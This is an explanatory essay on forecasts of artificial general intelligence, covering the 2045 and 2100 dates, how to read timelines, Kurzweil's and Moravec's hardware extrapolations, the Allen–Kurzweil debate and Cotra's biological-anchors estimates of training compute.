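# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence by 2045 or by 2100: their evidence and their uses

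## What is being predicted, and by when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, inventors and novelists were predicting when such a machine would arrive decades before the term became common. Two of the more common forecasts are that AGI will arrive around 2045 and that it will arrive before 2100. These are different kinds of statement, although they look like a bold and a cautious version of one prediction.

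"AGI around 2045" gives a date, so an arrival in 2031 or 2070 would prove it wrong. "AGI before 2100" is much easier to believe because it adds together the chances of every year left in the century, more than seventy of them, and an arrival in any of those years would make it true. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter on what might follow human-level AI, defended only "a substantial chance" of it before 2100 and could leave the year open. The common phrase "AGI by 2045" also covers every year up to its deadline, though many readers will take it to mean around 2045.

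One recent forecast contains both kinds of statement. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if AGI does arrive by then, a median arrival year of 2050.

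### What counts as arrival

A system might do every kind of desk work better than nearly all professionals but be unable to do physical repairs. It could, for example, draft a boiler's maintenance contract and tell the heating engineer which valve has failed, but it could not change the valve. Whether that system counts as AGI depends on whether the definition includes physical work.

A system that cannot change a boiler valve can still count as AGI under the general definition above, because changing a valve is not mainly a cognitive task. It can also count under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which excludes physical occupations such as heating engineering. That definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, while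 costing no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The answer is less clear under the definition used by the research organisation RAND. Its study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, so the answer depends on how much of that work is physical.

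The best-known surveys of AI researchers use two stricter targets. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The desk-work system meets neither definition, because it can't repair a boiler, which is a task, or do the whole job of a heating engineer, which is an occupation. The researchers surveyed expected some manual work to take longer to automate. Wiring a new house was one of only six tasks, out of 39, that they placed more than ten years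 away.

In that survey, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. One of their guesses is that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but forget it when they think about tasks. If so, some of the researchers behind the 2047 figure were forecasting a system that could do only desk work.

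Transformative AI is a different target because it is defined by its effects. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A machine that took over all desk work might well do that even if it did no physical work. The same machine would not count if firms barely used it, and a collection of narrower systems could count even if none of them were an AGI.

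The technological singularity goes further still: it is a supposed point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. The arrival of the desk-work system would not itself be the singularity, but the system might help bring it about, because designing better AI is largely desk work.

Sarma and colleagues judge that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement over dates, but that much of it remains when people agree on the terms and look at the same data, even among colleagues with similar training. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives an example of disagreement over dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median AGI year of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away.

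### Kurzweil's 2029 and his 2045

The year 2045 is famous mostly because Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, predicted the singularity for that year. His date for human-level AI is 2029.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that people conversing with a machine by text could not tell it from a human being. He had already given 2029 as the deadline in a 1999 book. Around 2045, he expects people to merge with computers by connecting their brains to the cloud and thinking with both, which will enlarge human intelligence so much that nobody today can picture the result. He kept both dates in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, and that June he told Science Friday that he was "sticking with" 2045 (*‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil,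 The Singularity is Near* (2015) also lists the Turing test under 2029 and the singularity under 2045, and reports that he worked out the second date largely from trends in computer hardware.

So "Kurzweil predicts AGI by 2045" is technically true, but the date is sixteen years later than the one he forecast, 2029. The mistake is easy to make. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quoted him correctly on both dates, then explained the singularity in their own words as the point when technology leads to machines smarter than human beings. Anyone who combines that explanation with the headline will think he expects smarter-than-human machines in 2045, without learning that he expects human-level ones in 2029. TIME's profile *Ray Kurzweil* mentions that the magazine's 2011 cover story had 2045 in its title, which must have made that date even better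 known.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is ambiguous about physical work. In his books, it concerns the Turing test, which is conducted entirely in text and requires no physical skill. On Science Friday, he said it also covered AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do," which, taken literally, includes physical work such as working on boilers.

### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability. A full timeline is a probability distribution, with a chance for each year and some chance for "never". Most forecasters give only one, two or three points on it. The table shows an invented forecaster's timeline for AGI.

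| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | The same chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2035 | 25% | 31% |
| 2040 | 40% | 50% |
| 2045 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2060 | 65% | 81% |
| 2099 | 80% | 100% |

This forecaster's median is 2045, the year by which she thinks the chance of AGI reaches one half. She gives 2045 itself only about two points, because her total rises by ten points between the end of 2040 and the end of 2045. Reporting that she "expects AGI in 2045" would therefore be misleading. Her most likely years are in the 2030s, at three points each. Half of her probability lies after 2045, including 20 points for the next century or never. If AGI arrived in 2034, or still had not arrived in 2070, that would not show that she had reasoned badly.

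The right-hand column is a conditional forecast, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. She gives that an 80% probability, so dividing each figure in the middle column by 0.8 gives the conditional figure, and the median moves from 2045 to 2040. A newspaper could report either year as her forecast, although her beliefs are the same in both columns.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is a date of this second kind, conditional on AGI arriving this century. On the same condition, its experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held those views and also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century would put its unconditional chance at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because each published number is the median answer to a separate question, and perhaps no single expert gave all of them.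 Still, "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition, and without it the date would be several years later.

The survey figure for HLMI is also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," so a researcher who feared a world war in the 2030s was supposed to ignore that risk when answering. The FAOL question did not include that instruction.

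"Median" can mean one person's 50% year, as in the table, or the middle answer of a group, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose five people give 50% years of 2029, 2032, 2045, 2075 and never. The group's median is 2045, though only one person gave that year and none of the others is within a decade of it.

The method used to combine a group's answers affects the result. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% and the middle answer is 10%. For the 2047 figure, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points each researcher supplied, averaged the curves year by year, and found the year when the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers from the same survey, took the middle curve instead of the average, and got a 50% year of 2073.

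He is very unsure that the middle curve is the better choice. He is surer that nobody should reduce the survey to the year by which the chance of full automation reaches 50%, and he would rather report a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even those two points don't show how much the researchers disagree. He estimates that a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

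### The first forecasts

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in a 1950 essay. He did not specify how to run it, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had to write their own rules when they bet on the 2029 date. A year after the essay, Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (reprinted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

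The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that most writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Kurzweil quotes this sentence in his 2005 book but leaves out the condition.

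Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Like a forecast of "AGI before 2100", this is a cumulative probability up to a deadline, and the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the singularity its best-known early dates. He argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years. Because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probability to "surprised". His target was also wider than AGI, since he would have counted computer networks that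 "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He allowed that it might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, he wrote, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off before closing the gap.

As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left, and forecasts of AGI range from well inside it to long after it. Sarma and colleagues found that some leaders of the leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. The large groups of experts give later dates, 2047 for HLMI in the researchers' survey and 2050 on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Many of their members expect dates well after mid-century.

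## The 2045 date: extrapolating computer hardware

The 2045 date comes from a price trend. Throughout the twentieth century, the amount of computing that a given sum of money could buy grew at least exponentially. Anyone who knew how much computing a human brain does could extend the trend to find when a machine of equal power would become cheap. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this for one brain in the 1990s, and Kurzweil did it for all human brains together in 2005.

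### Moravec's estimate for one brain

Nobody could measure the brain's computing directly, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with a part of it that engineers had already learned to imitate. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that picks out edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. His estimate has four steps:

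1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries signals about edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
2. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement in similar video, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
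4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This is the computing power needed for a program that does the brain's job without copying it neuron by neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each, which Moravec acknowledged was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

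Moravec checked his figure for the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

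The journal also published a debate, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which Anders Sandberg objected to extrapolating from the retina to the brain. The retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so this would cut Moravec's figure to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg wrote, apparently by mistake, that the correction would raise the estimate. Counting the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, and allowing one instruction for each, gave him 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

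Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that he had once used neuron counts himself and had estimated 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure.

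To turn the estimate into a date, Moravec asked when a machine "brain" would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target of 100 million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody would spend that much to do what a person could do. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) reports that personal computers costing a few thousand dollars passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Getting from there to the target takes a millionfold improvement, or about twenty doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years up to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. At those rates, twenty more doublings would take until 2037, 2027 and 2017 respectively. Moravec expected the necessary power in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030.

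An error in the brain estimate has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If the brain needs a hundred times more computing than Moravec thought, as Sandberg's count of signals implies, hardware needs fewer than seven extra doublings to match it. That delays the date by about seven years if computing doubles every year, or about ten years if it doubles every 18 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling.

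The arrival of cheap hardware would give a date for AGI only if intelligence followed soon after. Moravec believed that AI progressed at the pace of the computers available to it, which he also used to explain the field's disappointing record. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS because researchers' computer budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. Once the available computing power began to double every year, machines started to read text and recognise speech.

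In the same commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a funder who believed this should fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough computing power in year 20, while ten researchers with very expensive ones would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, in effect conceding that hardware is not the only limit. Hanson also pointed out that progress had tracked hardware in chess, speech recognition and similar fields, which many researchers had avoided because they thought processing speed was the obstacle. Those researchers chose fields where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, which faster processors do not supply.

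In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec also left a long gap between hardware and intelligence. He expected robots with computers of 100 trillion instructions a second (the same 100 million MIPS) to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after his date for the home computer.

### Kurzweil's calculation for all brains

Kurzweil allowed 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) for reproducing what each region of a brain does. This was a hundred times Moravec's figure, and Kurzweil noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower than his. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ cps. He then multiplied 10¹⁶ by ten billion, the world population rounded up, to get 10²⁶ cps for the whole human race.

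AI Impacts has reconstructed the rest of the derivation from the 2005 book. The derivation requires only two more quantities: how much computing $1,000 buys and how much the world spends on computing each year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| World spending on computing in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Thousand-dollar machines which that buys | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
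| Computing capacity added in the year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| The same, divided by all human brains (10²⁶ cps) | 1 | 10⁹ |

The last cell is what Kurzweil describes as "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". On these figures, a thousand-dollar machine in the mid-2040s has the capacity of all human brains combined, and the world buys a billion such machines a year. Spending is the same in both columns, so the whole increase comes from the falling price of computing.

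Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045, when he expects machines to have a billion times the computing capacity of the whole human race. He does not place it in the early 2030s because he thinks the computing of that time will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines with a billion times humanity's capacity would transform society if machines that merely matched it would not. It suggests that the billionfold figure might make some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. This would make 2045 a latest date rather than a best guess.

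The choice of threshold shifts the date by several years. In the table, capacity grows a billionfold in about thirteen years, so a threshold of a thousand would have put the singularity in about 2036, and a threshold of a million in about 2041.

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil bases his comparison on the computers produced in a year, when he should count all the computers in use. This error matters little. If production doubles every year and no machine ever wears out, the total in use is only twice the latest year's production, which would bring the date forward by one year. A more serious problem is his claim that machine intelligence will be better than human intelligence because machines are more accurate and can always run at full capacity. A machine could have both advantages and still be worse overall.

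### How fast the price would have to fall

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 is a billionfold improvement, or about thirty doublings. The table allows 12 to 15 years for this, so the computing a dollar buys would have to double every five or six months. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had recorded doubling that fast. Both put the doubling time around 2000 at about one year, and Kurzweil noted that doubling every year gives a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that rate, the 10²⁶ cps in the table's last column would arrive in the early 2060s. In a 2009 interview with the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil expected the next billionfold gain to take 25 years, or one doubling every ten months.

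Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. He argues that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. He put it into equations in an appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He assumed that the computing power a unit of money buys (V) is proportional to the stock of knowledge about how to build computers (W), so V = c₁W, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both quantities grow exponentially.

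He then added the resources that people devote to computing, N, which also grow exponentially and help to produce knowledge (dW/dt = c₂NV). This makes growth doubly exponential, meaning that the exponential growth rate itself rises exponentially. His data seemed to fit, with doublings every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. But if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, knowledge will grow more slowly than in his equations, and the doubling time may stop shrinking or get longer.

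The same appendix contains a curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

He read off 10¹⁶ cps, the capacity of one human brain, for 2023, and 10²⁶ cps, that of the whole human race, for 2049, about four years after the date he used to fix the singularity. The curve passes 10¹⁷ cps in about 2026, several years before the early 2030s, where his main calculation puts it. The main calculation therefore starts the final billionfold increase later than the curve does and finishes it earlier, which shortens the doubling time to five or six months. On the curve, the same increase takes about 23 years, with a doubling every nine months on average. For 2045 the curve gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps. With spending of a trillion dollars, that year's new computers would have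 about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, rather than a billion times.

Kurzweil showed that knowledge would become infinite at a definite date if it grew at a rate proportional to some power of itself greater than one, but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and not to a point of infinity. So 2045 is the year in which he expected a smooth curve to pass a level he had chosen, not a year in which the curve becomes infinite.

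Critics have also doubted that the law is general. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* suggests that he cherry-picked his examples, since the book leaves out the many technologies that have not improved exponentially. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess took up Kurzweil's statement that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the year-2000 rate, in fourteen years and then again in seven. Bess argued that the sequence soon becomes absurd if continued. If every step took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit in before 2028. Under Kurzweil's stated rule, however, the rate of progress only doubles every decade, which gives about 15,000 years' worth over the century (he rounds to "on the order of 20,000") and never reaches infinity.

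### S-curves

Theodore Modis, who studies technological forecasting, objects that exponential growth in the real world eventually slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-curve. *Technological singularity*, on doc.surf, lists him among people who dispute the singularity, along with Gordon Moore, whose observation about transistors became Moore's law.

The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. In the simplest version, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its original rate, a difference too small to detect in data on computer prices. At 50%, it runs at half the original rate. A forecaster with only the early data can't tell where the ceiling is or whether there is one.

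In his 2005 book, Kurzweil accepted that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over when the old one flattens out. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such technology and expected three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth. He calculated that the ultimate limit for a kilogram of matter is at least 10⁴² calculations per second, far more than the 10²⁶ that his date requires.

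Moravec had some history to support this view. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, experienced engineers published many articles warning that progress was about to end, but it sped up. A similar round of warnings followed in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres. These episodes are good evidence against trusting any particular announcement that the trend is over, but much weaker evidence that a successor technology will always be ready, at the right price, in time to keep the doublings on schedule. Even if physics permits 10⁴² calculations per second, no one may find a way to manufacture the machine. AI systems in 2026 still run on integrated circuits, Kurzweil's fifth technology.

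### From a billionfold to a millionfold

Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps the 2045 date but changes the figure forecast for that year. According to its publisher's summary, Kurzweil now expects that AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and that connecting brains to AI will enhance human intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045.

The million is smaller than the billion of 2005, but the two numbers measure different things. In 2005, Kurzweil compared the machine intelligence created in one year with all the human intelligence of the day. The million is the factor by which he expects people to expand their own intelligence when they merge with AI. He had previously used a billion for this too. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as saying that by merging with AI, people would multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" in 2045.

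The date stayed at 2045 even though lowering the threshold from a billion to a million removes about ten doublings. If the threshold set the date and the hardware forecast had stayed the same, the singularity should have moved ten years closer at one doubling a year, or about four at the pace in the table. It seems more likely that the date no longer depends on the calculation that first produced it than that slower hardware growth happened to cancel the lower threshold exactly.

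Kurzweil still presents the hardware trend as his evidence. *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*, published in The New York Times when he was 76, describes him holding up a chart of the computing power that a dollar had bought over the previous 85 years. He said the rising line showed why the singularity was only twenty years away.

### Where the software would come from

A computer as powerful as a brain needs the right program to do anything intelligent. Kurzweil wrote that the software of intelligence was "even more critical" than the hardware. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. In his account, the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, databases of scans were growing as fast, and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by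 the mid-2020s, in time for his 2029 date.

AI Impacts objects that this argument shows at most that software will develop fast, not that it will keep pace with hardware. Sharper scans and bigger databases are inputs to neuroscience and don't measure how much anyone understands. Twice as much data does not necessarily produce twice as much understanding.

In October 2011, Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, attacked this part of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review*, in an article with his colleague Mark Greaves. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs it, the argument runs:

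1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, because they have barely begun and their progress is irregular, not exponential.
4. Duplicating a brain is unlikely by then too, because even a good scan is useless to someone who does not know how the parts behave.
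5. Building an equivalent from scratch is just as unlikely, because AI research is far from its goal and is not improving exponentially either.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Premises 3 and 5 both rely on what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes their observation that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. Each advance uncovers more work, which slows the next one, whereas under Kurzweil's law each advance makes the next one easier.

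Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, had cited only a 2001 essay and had not answered the book's arguments. One of those arguments, which bears on the complexity brake, is that a brain region can be simpler to describe than a single neuron, just as an engineer can model a circuit that multiplies two numbers in a few formulas without tracking the physics of its hundreds of transistors. Moravec had made a related argument in 1998. He reasoned that the human genome's few billion bits are far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so much of the brain must consist of repeated structures that learning then shapes.

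In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) also replied that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Premise 4 was meant to rule out this approach, and neither side had the evidence to settle the matter. AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not given enough support for his claims about the pace of research. Saying that progress is slow and much work remains does not show that the work will take more than 34 years.

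Later AI progress has weakened premise 5 the most. The language models of the 2020s hold conversations and write software, and their developers built them without scanning a brain or explaining human cognition. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had programmed. Researchers still only partly understand how these systems work. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it has not slowed the third route as Allen expected. His first premise still stands, and his conclusion remains open, since 2045 is nineteen years away.

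The same progress weakens Kurzweil's explanation, though it does not count against his dates. Software arrived roughly when he expected, but from a different source. The method that worked is closer to one Moravec described in 1998. Moravec expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, to learn from large sets of training data. The manufacturer would then copy the finished programs into millions of machines. If software comes from training, a forecaster needs to know more than the speed of a brain. Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions a second and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations a second are estimates of the computation needed to run a mind, and the computation needed to train one could be the larger obstacle.

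## Estimating the computation needed to train a human-level system

Modern AI systems need computation both for training and for running. During training, developers feed the system huge numbers of examples and adjust it a little after each batch, which takes a fixed total of operations. Running the finished system takes a certain number of operations every second. Researchers count both in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated only the computation needed for running.

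*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate the total computation needed to train a human-level system. Ajeya Cotra wrote the draft report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety and is now called Coefficient Giving. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI (TAI) once many copies of it were running. She estimated the computation required using biological anchors, which are quantities from biology such as the computation a brain performs while growing up. She used six because nobody knows which is the right comparison.

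### One lifetime of a brain

Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith supplied the estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considered four estimation methods and consulted more than 30 experts. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. This figure is between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. A rough count of the brain's signals gives a similar answer. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes 0.1 to 2 signals a second. At one operation per signal, that makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

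The simplest anchor multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

In 2020 this was only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. Developers passed it within two years. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022). *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives second-hand estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. On those figures, training GPT-4.5 took at least a hundred times the computation of a human childhood. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) cites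 Epoch AI's estimate that the computation available for the largest training runs grows 3.6 times a year. If that pace has held, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 10²⁷ FLOP.

None of these models has yet had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's. So 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough with the training methods of the 2020s, and a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive based on that number alone would have been wrong. Passing that threshold shows very little about how much more computation is needed.

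Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ to be enough, so she multiplied it by about a thousand, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. Another reason was that human-made things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their counterparts in nature. Babies may also start with knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like, that a machine would have to acquire.

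She then adjusted the estimate because no company had yet trained a transformative model. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many firms could have paid for a far larger run. She reasoned that if a few thousand times AlphaStar's computation were enough to produce a transformative model, somebody would probably have trained one already. She ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between that and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

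### Brain-sized networks, genomes and evolution

Cotra put 65% of her weight on three anchors that use the brain to set the size of the model, and use experience with existing neural networks to work out how much training a model of that size needs. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × D.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. A language model takes in three or four words in that time. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's figure, to allow for AI designs in 2020 being less efficient than the brain.

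D is the number of training examples, which depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the network has. Based on existing networks, Cotra expected a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimated that D grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Her median for D was 22 trillion examples, according to a reader's comment on her later post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

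H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to work before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word of a text and a few minutes at most for handling a customer's phone call. If the model has to learn how to master new skills over several months, each attempt to master a skill is one example, and H could be months or years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

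Cotra divided this range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. Each median is roughly a thousand times the one before. For the short horizon, the calculation is 10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³), or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra worked with full probability distributions and rounded her median estimate to 10³¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years but uses far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution produced the brain by searching among genomes of that size, so perhaps a model needs only that many parameters. Cotra was sceptical because mice have genomes about as large as ours, and the same reasoning gives too low a cost for matching a mouse. By her calculation, a mouse-sized model that could learn new video games would have cost about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody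 had produced one despite various attempts.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, a period of roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most of those animals were tiny, so she assumed that 10²¹ were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, running at 10⁴ FLOP per second. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. She doubted that training would need more than this. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than these estimates imply all animal brains did in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

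| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
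| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples lasting about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

The cumulative weight, starting from the anchor that requires the least computation, reaches its halfway point in the medium-horizon row. All the FLOP figures are based on 2020 algorithms.

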